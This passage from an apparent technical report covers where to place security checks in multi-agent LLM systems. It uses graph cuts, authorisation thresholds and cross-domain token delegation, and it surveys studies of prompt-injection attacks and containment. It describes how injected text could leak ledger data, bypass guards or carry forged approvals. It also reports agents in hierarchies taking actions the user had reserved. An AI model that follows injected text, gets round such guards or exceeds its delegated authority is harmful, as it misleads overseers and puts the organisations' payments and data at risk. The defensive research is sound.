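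The table shows no arrow from the bank, but a bank transfer usually carries a reference that the payee can read. If the payment agent can write free text there, ledger data can also leave by the route L→P→B→S, so removing L's access to the notes doesn't keep the accounts secret. A check that compares only the payee and the amount doesn't close this route, which is why step 3 includes noting the harm each guard prevents. The guard would have to write the reference itself, using the purchase order number. In real incidents, agents have also used links that nobody had drawn.

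An agent can bypass a guard if it has another path to the same action. If the password for the bank's website is in a file that X can read, then X has its own arrow to B, and the check on the payment agent is no longer a cut.

A designer who is unsure about an arrow can draw it anyway, because a false arrow adds at most some unnecessary guards, while a missing one can invalidate the whole result. But drawing every conceivable influence may put everything in a single group, which gives no guidance.

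The method also assumes that an attack always passes along every arrow. To reach the bank, the supplier's text would have to get through three models, M, X and P, and some of them might resist it. The method therefore overstates how often an attack would succeed. For payments this is the right error to make, since attackers can keep trying, but it may lead to unnecessary guards on links whose misuse would be easy to repair.

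Finally, agents can change the graph as they work, for example by starting other agents, whereas Guttman and Rowe's proof assumes that the channels stay fixed. One remedy is to enforce the graph as drawn. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* represents the permitted message flows between agents as a directed graph and checks for departures from it, which caught 84% of attempts to pass an injection from agent to agent. An injection that uses only permitted flows could still get through, as the supplier's would.

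### Cuts in program code

Researchers used graph cuts to place security checks well before people built agents on language models. In some programming languages, for example, a programmer can label data as confidential or public, and the compiler rejects a program in which confidential data might affect something public. An older program may contain many such flows, and the programmer has to insert checks that let the legitimate ones through.

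In *Automating Security Mediation Placement*, King, Jha and colleagues (2010) automated the search for places to put these checks. They turned a program into a graph whose arrows show what can affect what. For a small model language, they proved that a set of checks resolves every error the compiler reports exactly when it cuts every forbidden path in the graph. One of their test programs, logrotate, renames old system logs according to a configuration file. An attacker who controlled a file name in that configuration could make the program overwrite another file, much as Tymshare's customer overwrote the billing records.

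Their tool analysed Java programs of more than 20,000 lines in under 100 seconds. In a database program called tinySQL, an earlier method based on error traces highlighted 553 places for a programmer to consider, while each minimum cut contained 10. But the tool suggested 48 cuts of that size, so someone still had to choose among them.

The researchers also removed expert-placed checks from programs and let the tool suggest replacements. They classed more than 80% of its choices as similar to the experts', but their standard was loose. By their counts, only 13 of the 136 suggested places matched exactly, and most of the others were just in the same block of code. Where the tool and the experts disagreed, the tool generally used fewer checks, while the experts preferred more expressive ones. This is the same choice as between S→M and P→B. A programmer could exclude a place by giving it an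 infinite weight, but the tool couldn't judge what kind of check would work at a given place.

*Leveraging "Choice" to Automate Authorization Hook Placement* (Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy, 2012) addresses the related problem of where to put authorisation checks in servers whose clients distrust one another.

Some versions of the problem are much harder than finding one minimum cut. With several pairs of sources and targets, King, Jha and colleagues used an approximation because they knew of no efficient exact method. Dan, Sridharan and colleagues also use minimum cuts to find places to fix programs, and they show that the problem is NP-hard in their kind of graph, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. A company with a few dozen links can have a computer try the combinations.

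### Cuts in running agents

A compiler can often determine that one variable affects a file name and another doesn't. But in an agent, anything in the context window may affect any output, so a cautious designer has to draw an arrow from everything the agent has read to everything it does next.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of the drawbacks of this caution. Before each tool call by a single agent, the system draws a graph of how data has moved. The sources are untrusted content and protected data, and the target is the call's effect, if a rule classes that effect as unsafe. The system then computes the minimum cut. Links from earlier calls have infinite weight because nothing can undo them, so the system can intervene only in the pending call. A second component compares the call's concrete effects with what the user authorised.

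Li and colleagues tested the components separately on 1,167 cases, using the model Qwen-3.8-27B. The table gives the results for two benchmarks of agents under attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: usefulness score | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Minimum cut only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
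| Check of effects only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |

The cut stopped every attack in these tests, but it also stopped most or all of the useful work. On AgentDyn, the system proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, presumably because most useful actions depend on something the agent has read. Li and colleagues therefore let the second component restore calls that the cut had blocked. This makes the agent usable again, but, as they acknowledge, it removes the guarantee that no path remains. Simply closing P→B would likewise stop the company's legitimate payments along with the frauds. The graph is useful for finding where to put a check, but the check has to distinguish good requests from bad ones.

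A cut can also limit the damage after an attack or error has begun to spread. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which agent read what. When an alert identifies a bad output, the system follows the record forwards to find everything that output has affected. It then computes which permissions to withdraw to contain the damage with the least disruption, measured mainly by how much healthy work would stop.

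In one test, a planning agent gave a smart-home assistant a corrupted schedule, and the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then the assistant had typically sent 7 wrong commands to a lamp, and 13 more were still to come. Blocking the planner's output prevented none of the 13, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking every device prevented all of them but also stopped an unrelated automation agent. The minimum cut withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, which prevented all 13 and left the other agent running. The assistant kept giving users wrong answers from the schedule, because the researchers had told the system to protect only the devices.

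The invoice system could need the same treatment. If the company discovers that X accepted a forged invoice yesterday, isolating X isn't enough, because the false figures may already be in the notes and L may have read them.

Zhan and colleagues assume that the alert identifies the right source and that agents don't try to evade the record-keeping. Their system also needs records to arrive promptly, but they arrived 52 to 91 seconds late when 63 agents were spread over 63 simulated sites. In tests at this and two smaller scales, harmful actions occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. They also prove that choosing the lowest-cost set of controls is NP-hard in general if one switch can remove several links, as the company's email gateway would. The problem becomes easy again when each switch acts at a single node and the switches at each node are nested, as when pausing an agent also blocks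 its messages.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies cuts to the conditions for an attack instead of to the links. In its scenario, a hidden compromise in many agents leads to large-scale destructive actions. A single control, a reliable authorisation gate outside the agents, would block every route. Without such a gate or another control common to all routes, a defender would need several controls at once, such as isolating the channels that could trigger the attack and stopping it from spreading between agents. The paper warns that "not every mathematical cut is equally enforceable".

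### Preventing, instructing and monitoring

The company can't put an exact check on every link, so it also needs to decide where weaker controls are acceptable. In *Response to NIST/CAISI Request for Information*, Nicholls (2026) proposes the *Enforcement Location Principle* for making this decision. It requires software at the boundaries of trust domains to prevent disallowed actions. Inside a domain, it allows agents to be governed by instructions they interpret for themselves. It requires monitoring both at the boundaries and inside the domains.

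| Kind of control | Place | Example in the invoice system | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | At boundaries | Software compares the payee and amount with the company's records | The software has a bug, or an agent finds a way around it |
| Instruct | Inside a domain | X has instructions to flag invoices that look unusual | The agent misreads or ignores the instruction, or an attacker manipulates it |
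| Monitor | Across both | Staff get an alert when the payment check refuses several requests | The alert comes after the damage |

The principle is one person's proposal, not a standard. Barton Edward Nicholls submitted it on 9 March 2026, with the AI model Claude as co-author, in response to a request for public comments that NIST (2026) published in January. Nicholls works for a network products company whose technology underlies the multi-agent system he analysed.

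The submission's figures are estimates. Nicholls puts agents' resistance to attack at 40–65% when they rely only on their instructions, but he hadn't yet run the benchmark he designed to test this. He also concludes that all nine agent platforms in his survey break the principle in some way, based on public documentation and without contacting any of the vendors.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the responses to NIST, also lists a deterministic enforcement layer among the most frequent requests. These requests show only that the idea is popular. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using poisoned shared memory and a forged approval in a document to attack a chain of four agents. They found that authorisation built into the system's structure could contain a compromised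 agent even when the models' judgement had failed.

The principle is hard to apply literally because it depends on what counts as a boundary. If boundaries follow ownership, it requires an exact check on the supplier's email, which software can't provide for free text. If boundaries follow the groups in the graph, it requires exact checks at X→P, L→P and P→B, although a check at one of the three is enough to prevent a false payment. A more practical version would require an exact check on every link in the cuts the company relies on and allow weaker controls elsewhere.

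Exact checks at a few points also leave the agents more freedom everywhere else. Brooker (2026) argues on his blog that safeguards inside an agent conflict with the reason for using one. People use agents to handle cases nobody planned for, but reasoning about what an agent might do requires limiting that flexibility. With the guard at P→B, the company can let X interpret unfamiliar invoice layouts freely, because X can't pay anyone by itself.

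Instructions can cover matters that no exact rule does, such as whether the description on an invoice fits the goods, but a long list of instructions is hard to rely on. Nicholls calculates that an agent following each of ten instructions 90% of the time will follow all ten only 35% of the time, if its lapses are independent.

Whether monitoring is enough depends on how quickly someone can respond. In the smart-home test, the next wrong lamp command typically came 7.6 seconds after the alert, and a control message could take more than 2 seconds to reach the busiest site. The system therefore counted a control only if it could arrive in time. A bank transfer that clears within seconds leaves little time to respond, so monitoring can't replace the check at P→B. Monitoring is better suited to a slow leak of prices over many emails, because a reviewer who notices the third email can prevent later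 ones.

An exact check also gives the people monitoring the system a clear warning sign. If the check at P→B rejects five payments in an hour, something upstream has probably gone wrong, even though no money has moved. The company should decide in advance who may suspend M or X when that happens, because it cannot stop the supplier's agent.

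## Messages, approvals and actions as separate boundaries

The arrows in the invoice graph stand for any kind of influence. That is right for tracing an attack, but it does not distinguish an agent that forwards an approval from a manager who gives one. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single arrow with three relations: who can deliver a message, who can approve an action, and who can request it. The paper is an October preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

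### One reimbursement, three relations

An employee has claimed $100 in expenses, and the company's ledger shows that the claim isn't approved. But a relay agent brings the payment agent a signed message that the claim is approved.

The *communication graph* shows which agents can deliver messages to which others. An arrow from the relay to the payment agent means that the relay may pass on the approval, but not that it may sign one or use the payment tool.

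The *authorisation hypergraph* lists the groups of signers whose joint approval is enough for each protected action. A hypergraph is a graph whose links can join more than two points, so one link can represent a group. A signer can be any person, service or agent that independently holds a signing key. If any two of the managers A, B and C may approve a reimbursement, the qualified groups are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}.

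The *execution graph* shows who can request the payment and whether the payment tool checks the approval before it pays. If the tool doesn't check, the payment agent can pay the $100 without approval.

One agent may appear in all three structures, and designers can merge the structures by accident. For example, if the payment agent treats any message from a "manager agent" as an approval, anyone who can get a message delivered under that name can approve payments.

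### What the payment tool checks

The payment agent submits its request with a proof, which is a set of signed statements. Let *S*(π) be the set of different signers whose signatures on the proof π are genuine. The tool accepts π for the action *x* if

Bind(π) and Fresh(π) and *Q* ⊆ *S*(π) for at least one qualified group *Q*.

*Bind* means the signatures cover this particular claim and payment, including the object, its version and the scope of the approval. An approval for last month's $100 taxi fare therefore can't authorize payment for this month's dinner. *Fresh* means the proof is within its time limit. The last condition requires signatures from everyone in some qualified group, and two signatures from the same manager count as one.

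The tool has to run this check itself. The payment agent may see a description of the proof, but a language model can't verify a digital signature by reading about it.

The check does not establish that the claim is true, and even its freshness requirement applies only to the proof. If two managers approve the claim at nine o'clock and someone corrects the ledger at ten, a proof valid until noon will still pass at eleven.

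### The authority cut

Zhu and colleagues define the *authority cut* of an action as the size of its smallest qualified group:

κ(*x*) = min |*Q*|, taken over all qualified groups *Q*.

The authority cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. For a reimbursement, the cut is one if a single manager can approve it, and two if managers A and B must both sign or if any two of the three managers can approve it together. The authority cut measures how hard it is to get a false approval past a guard, while a minimum cut shows where to put the guard.

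The number depends on four assumptions:

- Each signer controls its own key, and nobody can forge or share keys.
- Honest signers don't sign false claims that they have no support for.
- A compromised signer can sign any well-formed false claim.
- The tool can't look up the truth for itself.

If keys were shared or honest signers were careless, an attacker might need to compromise fewer signers than the cut indicates. If the tool could consult the ledger, even compromising a full set of signers might not be enough. Like any guard, the tool must also check every payment.

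The assumption about honest signers is hard to meet when the signers are agents. If a forged receipt deceives two agents, the attacker gets two genuine signatures without stealing a key. Agents built on the same model are more likely to be deceived together.

The cut also does not measure how many qualified groups an attacker can choose from. Suppose each manager has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. If A and B must both sign, an attacker has a 1% chance of being able to obtain a false approval. If any two of three managers may sign, the chance rises to 2.8%, although the cut is two in both cases. The two-of-three rule does, however, let the company pay expenses while one manager is on holiday.

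### Fixed and rewritten messages

Zhu and colleagues ran separate experiments on the three relations, using invented tasks such as reimbursements. Each task had two versions. The agent saw the same claim in both, but a hidden record made it true in one and false in the other. No agent could tell the versions apart, so the experiments measure how readily models act on a claim, not how well they detect lies. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Several experiments cover only some of these models because the others failed checks the researchers had set in advance.

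The first experiment varied a message's route but kept its final text the same. It used 120 tasks and 12,480 model calls. The researchers had defined a large difference as one of at least 10 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, and none of their 27 comparisons met that standard. This isn't surprising, since the acting agent received the same words every time and no information about the route. The result is mainly useful as a control for the next experiment. It doesn't prove that routes have no effect, because the researchers didn't test for equivalence.

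They then let the relays rewrite the message in 30 tasks and 20,160 calls. The table compares two of the four routes, A and D, under one approval policy. Each figure is the share of false claims that led to the protected action on route D, minus the share on route A, in percentage points.

| Model | Same final message | Rewritten message | Rewritten, with the trials reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | −33.3 | −40.0 |
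| Claude Sonnet 5 | +3.3 | −16.7 | −23.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0 | 0 | −3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +3.3 | +6.7 | +6.7 |

Route D led to far fewer false actions with GPT-5.4 and slightly more with Llama. Across all policies and routes, 10 of 27 comparisons showed a large difference, but none recurred in three models. The routes varied in several ways besides length, so the experiment can't show which feature mattered.

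Damaged signatures probably don't explain the differences, since valid proofs survived in at least 97.5% of cases even on route D. A restriction written in ordinary prose has no signature to protect it. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions and nobody attacked the system. In one, the agents had to check supplier payments and prepare a batch but issue nothing until the user approved, although they had the tools to issue the payments.

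Across five models, single agents took a reserved action in an average of 0.4% of tasks, and networks of equal peers did so in 0.7%. Hierarchies, where supervisors divide the work among other agents, did so in 11.7%. Their rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. When a restriction was lost, it was lost at the first handoff more than 70% of the time. Companies still have a reason to use hierarchies, because they completed 97.1% of tasks, compared with 86.1% for peer networks.

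The researchers tried two remedies. One derived a policy from the user's original request, kept it outside the chain of agents, and checked every tool call against it. This reduced reserved actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by only 1.6 points overall. Some reserved actions still went through, partly because the test automatically approved any action that should have waited for the user. The other remedy passed the policy from agent to agent and let each agent narrow it. This stopped every reserved action but cut completion by up to 36.3 points, because supervisors withheld permissions the work required.

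### Signs of authority

Zhu and colleagues tested whether agents act more wisely when they can see who made a claim. They attached different information to the same claims, in 60 tasks and 1,800 calls. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of false claims on which the model chose the protected action, followed by the percentage of true ones.

| Attached to the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
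|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 / 0 | 50.0 / 56.7 | 98.3 / 95.0 |
| Wording that asserts authority | 0 / 0 | 50.0 / 46.7 | 98.3 / 98.3 |
| A verified identity | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 98.3 / 98.3 |
| Source details that are out of date or out of scope | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 46.7 / 48.3 |
| Metadata that confers no authority | 0 / 0 | 83.3 / 83.3 | 95.0 / 98.3 |

The information changed how often some models acted, but it didn't help them act on true claims instead of false ones. Nemotron stopped acting when it saw a verified identity, but acted much more often when it saw metadata that the researchers had included as a control, expecting it to have no effect. This makes it hard to attribute Nemotron's caution to the identity itself. Claude never acted and Llama nearly always did, so most of the labels had little room to change their behaviour.

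An earlier experiment with 24 tasks had the opposite result. When a claim came with an authenticated delegation of authority, Claude and Nemotron chose the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often for false claims, and more often by similar amounts for true ones. The treatment combined a proven identity with permission to approve, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

### Requests that never become payments

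The execution experiment gave each model 240 trials in which the claim was false and its proof was invalid. GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 0.8% of them, Claude in none, Nemotron in 52.1% and Llama in 54.2%. The tool refused all 257 requests.

The zero at the tool was guaranteed because the researchers built the tool to reject invalid proofs and sent every request through it. The request rates are more informative because they show how much each system depends on the tool. If the company had left an unguarded route to the payment system, more than half of these invalid approvals could have led to payments with Nemotron or Llama, but almost none with the other two models. Counting only completed payments would have made all four models look equally safe.

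After each refusal, the researchers gave the model an accurate copy of the record and another turn. In all 257 cases it chose a safe next step, such as asking for confirmation. Models can evidently use correct information when they have it, but this is weak evidence about whether they would look for it unprompted.

Another experiment tested ten kinds of defect in 30 tasks. Only the reuse of an out-of-date proof had a large effect in at least three models, reducing requests by 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama. A model can detect an old date in the text it reads, but not a forged signature that only the tool can examine.

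### A false claim with genuine signatures

Suppose an attacker controls the keys of managers A and B and uses both to sign a statement that the $100 claim is approved. The statement names the right claim and payment, it is recent, and A and B form a qualified group. The tool therefore pays, even though the ledger shows no approval.

Zhu and colleagues confirmed this in their final authorisation study, which used 80 tasks and 960 calls. Under all three signing policies, every false claim led to the protected action when the attacker had at least as many signers as the authority cut, and none did when the attacker had fewer. Every true claim also went through.

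The result comes from Llama alone. Claude and Nemotron produced correctly formatted output in a pilot but failed behavioural tests that could exclude a model for being cautious. The zero below the cut also doesn't show that Llama refuses bad approvals. In the other experiments, it acted on 98.3% of false claims with nothing attached and requested the action for over half of the invalid proofs.

An earlier study of Claude and Nemotron shows more clearly that the cut doesn't predict what a model will request. With no signer compromised, Nemotron still requested the action for 40% to 50% of false claims, although no valid proof of them could exist. Below the cut, Claude never requested the action for a false claim. At the cut, it did so for 40.0% of false claims under the single-signer policy, 33.3% when two particular signers were required, and 3.3% when any two of three were enough. Under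 the two-of-three policy, Claude also acted on only 0.8% of true claims, so a company using that system would avoid fraud mainly because it approved almost no reimbursements.

No experiment tested all three relations together. The researchers attempted one but excluded it after an audit found that relays had broken the required message format and the original checks had missed this. It therefore remains unknown how rewritten messages, compromised signers and a guarded tool would interact in a single workflow.

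A tool can catch a signed falsehood by consulting the ledger, as the check on the company's invoice payments does. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining an independent check like this with authentication and approval, though they didn't test the combination. An attacker would then have to corrupt the ledger as well as the signers. This works only if a reliable record exists. Whether a dinner was a business expense may depend on a manager's judgement, and if so, the company has no record to check the signed claim against. It can only require more signers and keep them independent.

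### Separation of duties

Requiring several people for a sensitive transaction is much older than AI agents. Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper on commercial and military security policies made this *separation of duties* central to computer security for business. The paper soon prompted a workshop on how to define information integrity, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

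Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives the example of paying by cheque. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque, so fraud requires all three to collude. The rule applies to each voucher separately, so a clerk named Tom may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but may not do both for the same voucher. Each voucher's record includes the name of whoever completed each step, and the computer rejects Tom's attempt to issue a cheque for a voucher he prepared.

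Sandhu says that Clark and Wilson thought this *dynamic* separation was too difficult to make compulsory. Sandhu disagreed, because the history of one voucher is short enough to store with the voucher. Businesses also found ways to separate duties without following Clark and Wilson's rules, as in a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that Nash and Poland describe.

Sandhu's example shows a gap in the authority cut, which counts only signers. The proof check doesn't prevent the payment agent from holding one of the three managers' keys. Under a two-of-three policy, an attacker who took over that agent could request the payment and would already have one of the two signatures needed. The company could close this gap with Sandhu's rule that nobody may perform two steps for the same claim.

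Sandhu argued that when programs make all the decisions in a transaction, the split should apply to the people who write, maintain and install the programs, so that no programmer can change all three steps. Some people at the time saw no purpose in splitting such transactions. Sandhu's reasoning also applies to agents. Two approving agents with separate keys give an authority cut of two, but if one engineer can rewrite both agents' instructions, a dishonest engineer can obtain both approvals alone.

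*L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents that builds in some of these separations. An agent can grant permissions to agents it starts but never to itself, and an agent that prepares a letter can't deliver it. Designers can also have one agent build a program and another run it. The approval specifies the program's exact bytes, so it doesn't cover an altered version. This serves the same purpose as binding a signature to one reimbursement.

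### When another agent adds no check

A system with more agents doesn't necessarily have more separation. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, in three coding products. For each outcome, it measures the smallest group of participants that could bring it about. The measure includes every route the researchers could find, so it covers requests and reviews as well as formal signatures.

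In two modes of OpenAI's Codex, 597 of the outcomes were possible, and 279 of those required a reviewer as well as the main agent. In the mode with full access, the main agent could bring about all 599 alone. Full access therefore made only two more outcomes possible, but it removed the need for a reviewer from nearly half of those that were already possible.

OpenCode, another coding product, has a planning mode that prevents the main agent from using the built-in file editor, but the agent can still change files from the command line. The planning and building modes allowed the same 537 outcomes, and one agent was enough for each. By contrast, adding a model as a reviewer to the default mode of Google's Gemini CLI raised the average number of participants required from 1.857 to 2.837, without changing which outcomes were possible.

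The subagents that Codex starts can inherit all of the main agent's permissions. If it starts ten that do, each of the eleven agents can do alone whatever the main agent could. Adding an approver can weaken the reimbursement policy in the same way. If the company lets a fourth manager approve claims alone, the authority cut falls from two to one.

Chen and colleagues count each reviewer as one participant, however careless or easily deceived, so Codex gets the same separation score whether its reviewer is a person or a model. They note that people accept most of the permission requests they see. The scores are upper limits, because the researchers may have missed a route that needs fewer participants.

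## How identity and authority cross between domains

Inside one company, a payment tool can check a manager's signature because the company knows which key belongs to which manager. When another company's agent sends a request, it presents credentials that the recipient didn't issue and often acts for a person the recipient doesn't know. The recipient has to work out which agent is calling and how much of that person's authority the agent may use.

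### One request from domain A to domain B

A manufacturer (domain A) stores its 4,000 supplier contracts with a document company (domain B), which runs an agent that can summarise them. Ana, a buyer at the manufacturer, asks the manufacturer's assistant for a summary of the 12 steel contracts that end this year. The IETF draft by King and colleagues describes how such a request could cross from A to B. The method relies on *access tokens*, signed digital passes that state what their holder may do and when they expire.

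The assistant starts with a token from the manufacturer that covers only this task. It presents the token to a *gateway*, an enforcement point between the two domains, and states what it intends to do. The gateway applies the manufacturer's policy, so the manufacturer doesn't have to depend on each agent to follow the company's rules about outsiders. It also makes the assistant prove that it holds the private key matching its credential, which prevents someone who has only copied the credential from posing as the assistant.

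The gateway then asks an authorisation server to exchange the token for one the document company accepts. This *token exchange* is part of OAuth, a family of standards for giving programs limited access. The server checks that the original token comes from an issuer it accepts and that the policy between the two companies allows the request. Without the exchange, the document company would have to honour permissions another company had written, or give the assistant a permanent password.

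The new token should allow only what the task requires. Here it allows reading the 12 contracts for 15 minutes, for this task only. If the server copied all of the assistant's permissions into the new token, anyone who stole it might be able to use them all.

The assistant sends the document agent the new token and a record of the *call chain*, which names Ana and every agent that has handled the request. Each side authenticates the other. The software around the document agent's model then checks the token, the call chain and the document company's own policy before it opens a contract. If it checked only the caller, a request on Ana's behalf would look the same as one on behalf of an intern who has no right to see contracts, and the intern could use the assistant as a confused deputy.

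The gateway and the document company also check whether anyone has revoked the credentials. The draft's diagram shows this check after the request, but its rules require that recipients be able to check before accepting a credential. Without the check, a stolen token may work until it expires. Even with the check, a revocation can take time to reach recipients, because they may store the answer for a few minutes, or for an hour where the risk is low. King and colleagues also let low-risk systems accept a credential when they can't reach the revocation service, and verify it later. An attacker who can disable that service could exploit this.

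Finally, both companies record who asked for what, on whose behalf, and which policy allowed it, and link their records to the same workflow. If either keeps no record, investigators may not be able to trace a bad outcome across the boundary. One section of the draft recommends that these records reveal any tampering, but another requires it.

This design makes the gateway an attractive target, because an attacker who controlled it might be able to approve requests for every agent behind it. King and colleagues list compromised gateways among the risks that remain.

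### What each domain has to define

The checks work only if each company has decided in advance what it will accept. King and colleagues require every trust domain to define its *trust anchors* (the keys or authorities from which it starts checking credentials), its credential policy, its rules for issuing, renewing and revoking credentials, and its audit requirements.

Two domains can each define all four and still have incompatible rules. Suppose the manufacturer tells its staff that it can cut off a compromised agent within five minutes, but the document company refreshes its list of revoked credentials only once an hour. The agent could keep reading contracts for most of that hour. The draft recommends that domains keep these rules consistent but provides no way to negotiate them.

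The call chain can also disclose too much. The document company needs evidence that an authorised buyer made the request, but it may not need Ana's name. King and colleagues suggest a pseudonym in such cases. The manufacturer would then have to record who is behind each pseudonym, or the audit trail would stop at the boundary.

The draft has expired and has no known successor. The IETF's workload identity working group, WIMSE, has instead adopted a proposal by others, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), as the basis for its own document. The proposal combines existing standards to address some of the same problems. Competing individual drafts include *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which combines several OAuth extensions, and *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo,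 2026), which proposes signed templates for agents' identities.

How identity standards and OAuth should divide the work is still unsettled. At a June meeting of the IETF's WIMSE group, one supporter of a proposed document worried that it felt like a "shopping list of standards". He wanted it to explain how the identity standards and OAuth work together, especially on authorisation (IETF, 2026).

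### Workload identity and the shared issuer

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a *workload*, which is a running program. They give each agent exactly one identifier, which can follow SPIFFE, a widely used standard for naming programs and giving them credentials. A SPIFFE identifier is a trust domain's name followed by a path. The shop's agents might have the domain `shop.example` and the paths `/agents/email` and `/agents/refund`.

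SPIFFE uses "trust domain" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a namespace in which one issuer uses its keys to vouch for every name. A company could have separate SPIFFE domains for testing and live systems, even if one manager controls both.

The issuer can check facts such as which machine a program runs on before giving it a credential. The credential is bound to the program's identifier and expires quickly, so the program must renew it regularly. Kasselman and colleagues reject the common alternative, an API key, because this fixed password is hard to replace and doesn't prove who is using it. They also forbid giving the language model access to any of the agent's credentials. The software around the model holds them, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them.

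The injection can still cause the model to request a harmful action, and the software will attach a genuine credential to that request. Checks on the machine and the program don't detect this, because a hijacked agent can be running exactly the software the issuer approved. If instructions in a customer's email take control of the shop's email agent, the agent's SPIFFE identifier stays the same.

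A shared issuer shows only that the same authority named two agents. This limit matters more as an issuer covers more agents. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes platforms that host many agents for each customer. Each customer has one issuer that signs for all of its agents, and an outside service establishes trust in that issuer once, through its published keys. The service then doesn't have to vet each new agent, but it relies on the platform to keep the agents apart.

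### Permissions that can only shrink

An agent that acts for someone must prove two identities, its own and its principal's. King and colleagues require a token to show both. The document company can then write a rule such as "the manufacturer's assistant may read steel contracts when it acts for a buyer". If the token showed only Ana's identity, she would appear in the log to have opened the contracts herself, and the company could not give her more access than her assistant.

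When one agent delegates to another, the recipient should get no more authority than the sender has. Let *P*ₖ be the set of permissions after hop *k*, and *R*ₖ the permissions that the task at that hop requires. Then

*P*ₖ = *P*ₖ₋₁ ∩ *R*ₖ.

The intersection can't contain anything outside *P*ₖ₋₁, so an agent that asks for too much gets only what the previous agent could have given it. The number of further delegations allowed falls by one at each hop, and a new token shouldn't outlast the one it came from.

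Suppose one of Ana's 12 contracts is in German, and the document agent sends it to a translation company's agent. The request has now made three hops, from Ana to the assistant, then to the document agent, then to the translation agent.

| Holder | May read | May edit | Time limit | Further delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | All 4,000 contracts | Yes | None | Up to policy |
| Manufacturer's assistant | The 40 steel contracts | No | 1 hour | 2 |
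| Document agent | The 12 that end this year | No | 15 minutes | 1 |
| Translation agent | The one in German | No | 5 minutes | 0 |

If the German contract contains a hidden instruction to fetch the other 3,999 contracts, the translation agent may try to obey it. The document company's storage system will reject the request because the agent's token covers only one file. It will also block the agent from changing the contract or passing its access to a fourth agent.

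The rule allows permissions to stay the same but not to grow. If the assistant and then the document agent each passed on access to all 40 contracts, the chain would be valid, but the translation agent could read 39 contracts it didn't need. Someone has to decide what access each task requires, and a decision that is too strict can block legitimate work, as it did in the MasDrift study.

A depth limit also does not restrict the number of recipients, which needs a separate limit. If one more level of delegation is allowed, the document agent could start a hundred translation agents, none of which could delegate further. Neither limit applies to text the agent has already read. The document agent can paste a contract into a message to anyone it can reach, without delegating anything.

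### Testing authority when the attacker controls the model

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes judging these arrangements by the *untrusted-model property*. A system has this property if an agent cannot exceed its explicitly delegated authority, use a stolen credential outside the workload it was issued to, or act without leaving a traceable record, even when an attacker completely controls the agent's output. The standard does not depend on how often injections succeed.

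They consider four adversaries. One tricks an agent into misusing authority it legitimately holds, as happened with Hardy's compiler. Another steals a token and uses it elsewhere. A third plants text that makes an agent seek or use permissions its task doesn't need. The fourth takes over a subagent that has received more authority than its task needs.

Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from these threats and compare nine existing standards against them. The table shows how many standards meet each requirement directly, according to their reading of the specifications.

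| Requirement | Standards that provide it directly |
|---|---|
| Every delegation traces back to a person's grant | 3 of 9 |
| Each hop can only narrow authority | 2 of 9 |
| A token works only for the workload it was issued to | 3 of 9 |
| Credentials expire quickly | 5 of 9 |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | 1 of 9 |
| Revocation reaches every enforcement point promptly | 0 of 9 |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | 0 of 9 |
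| Software outside the model makes the decision | 3 of 9 |

Some of the standards partly provide revocation and logging. None covers all eight requirements, and Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard way to combine them for delegation between agents. A designer who adopts OAuth or SPIFFE therefore still has to work out which requirements it does not meet.

They also examined four widely used ways of building agents. Three are programming frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen), and none met any of the eight requirements by default. The fourth, MCP's authorisation specification, met some of them. For example, it ties each token to one server, but it doesn't narrow permissions as one agent delegates to another. The frameworks aren't presented as controlling authorisation, so filling these gaps is left to developers.

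The evidence behind these findings is uneven. Dantuluri and Sundi ran an attack on LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, which is reasonable because the standard assumes the model has already failed. For CrewAI and AutoGen they only inspected the code, and for MCP they only read the specification. Their tables are inconsistent on whether MCP partly covers key changes, revocation and logging.

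Systems in use may be less secure than the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, in which Zhou and others found that more than 40% offered tools without authentication. All 119 OAuth servers tested in the study had at least one authentication flaw.

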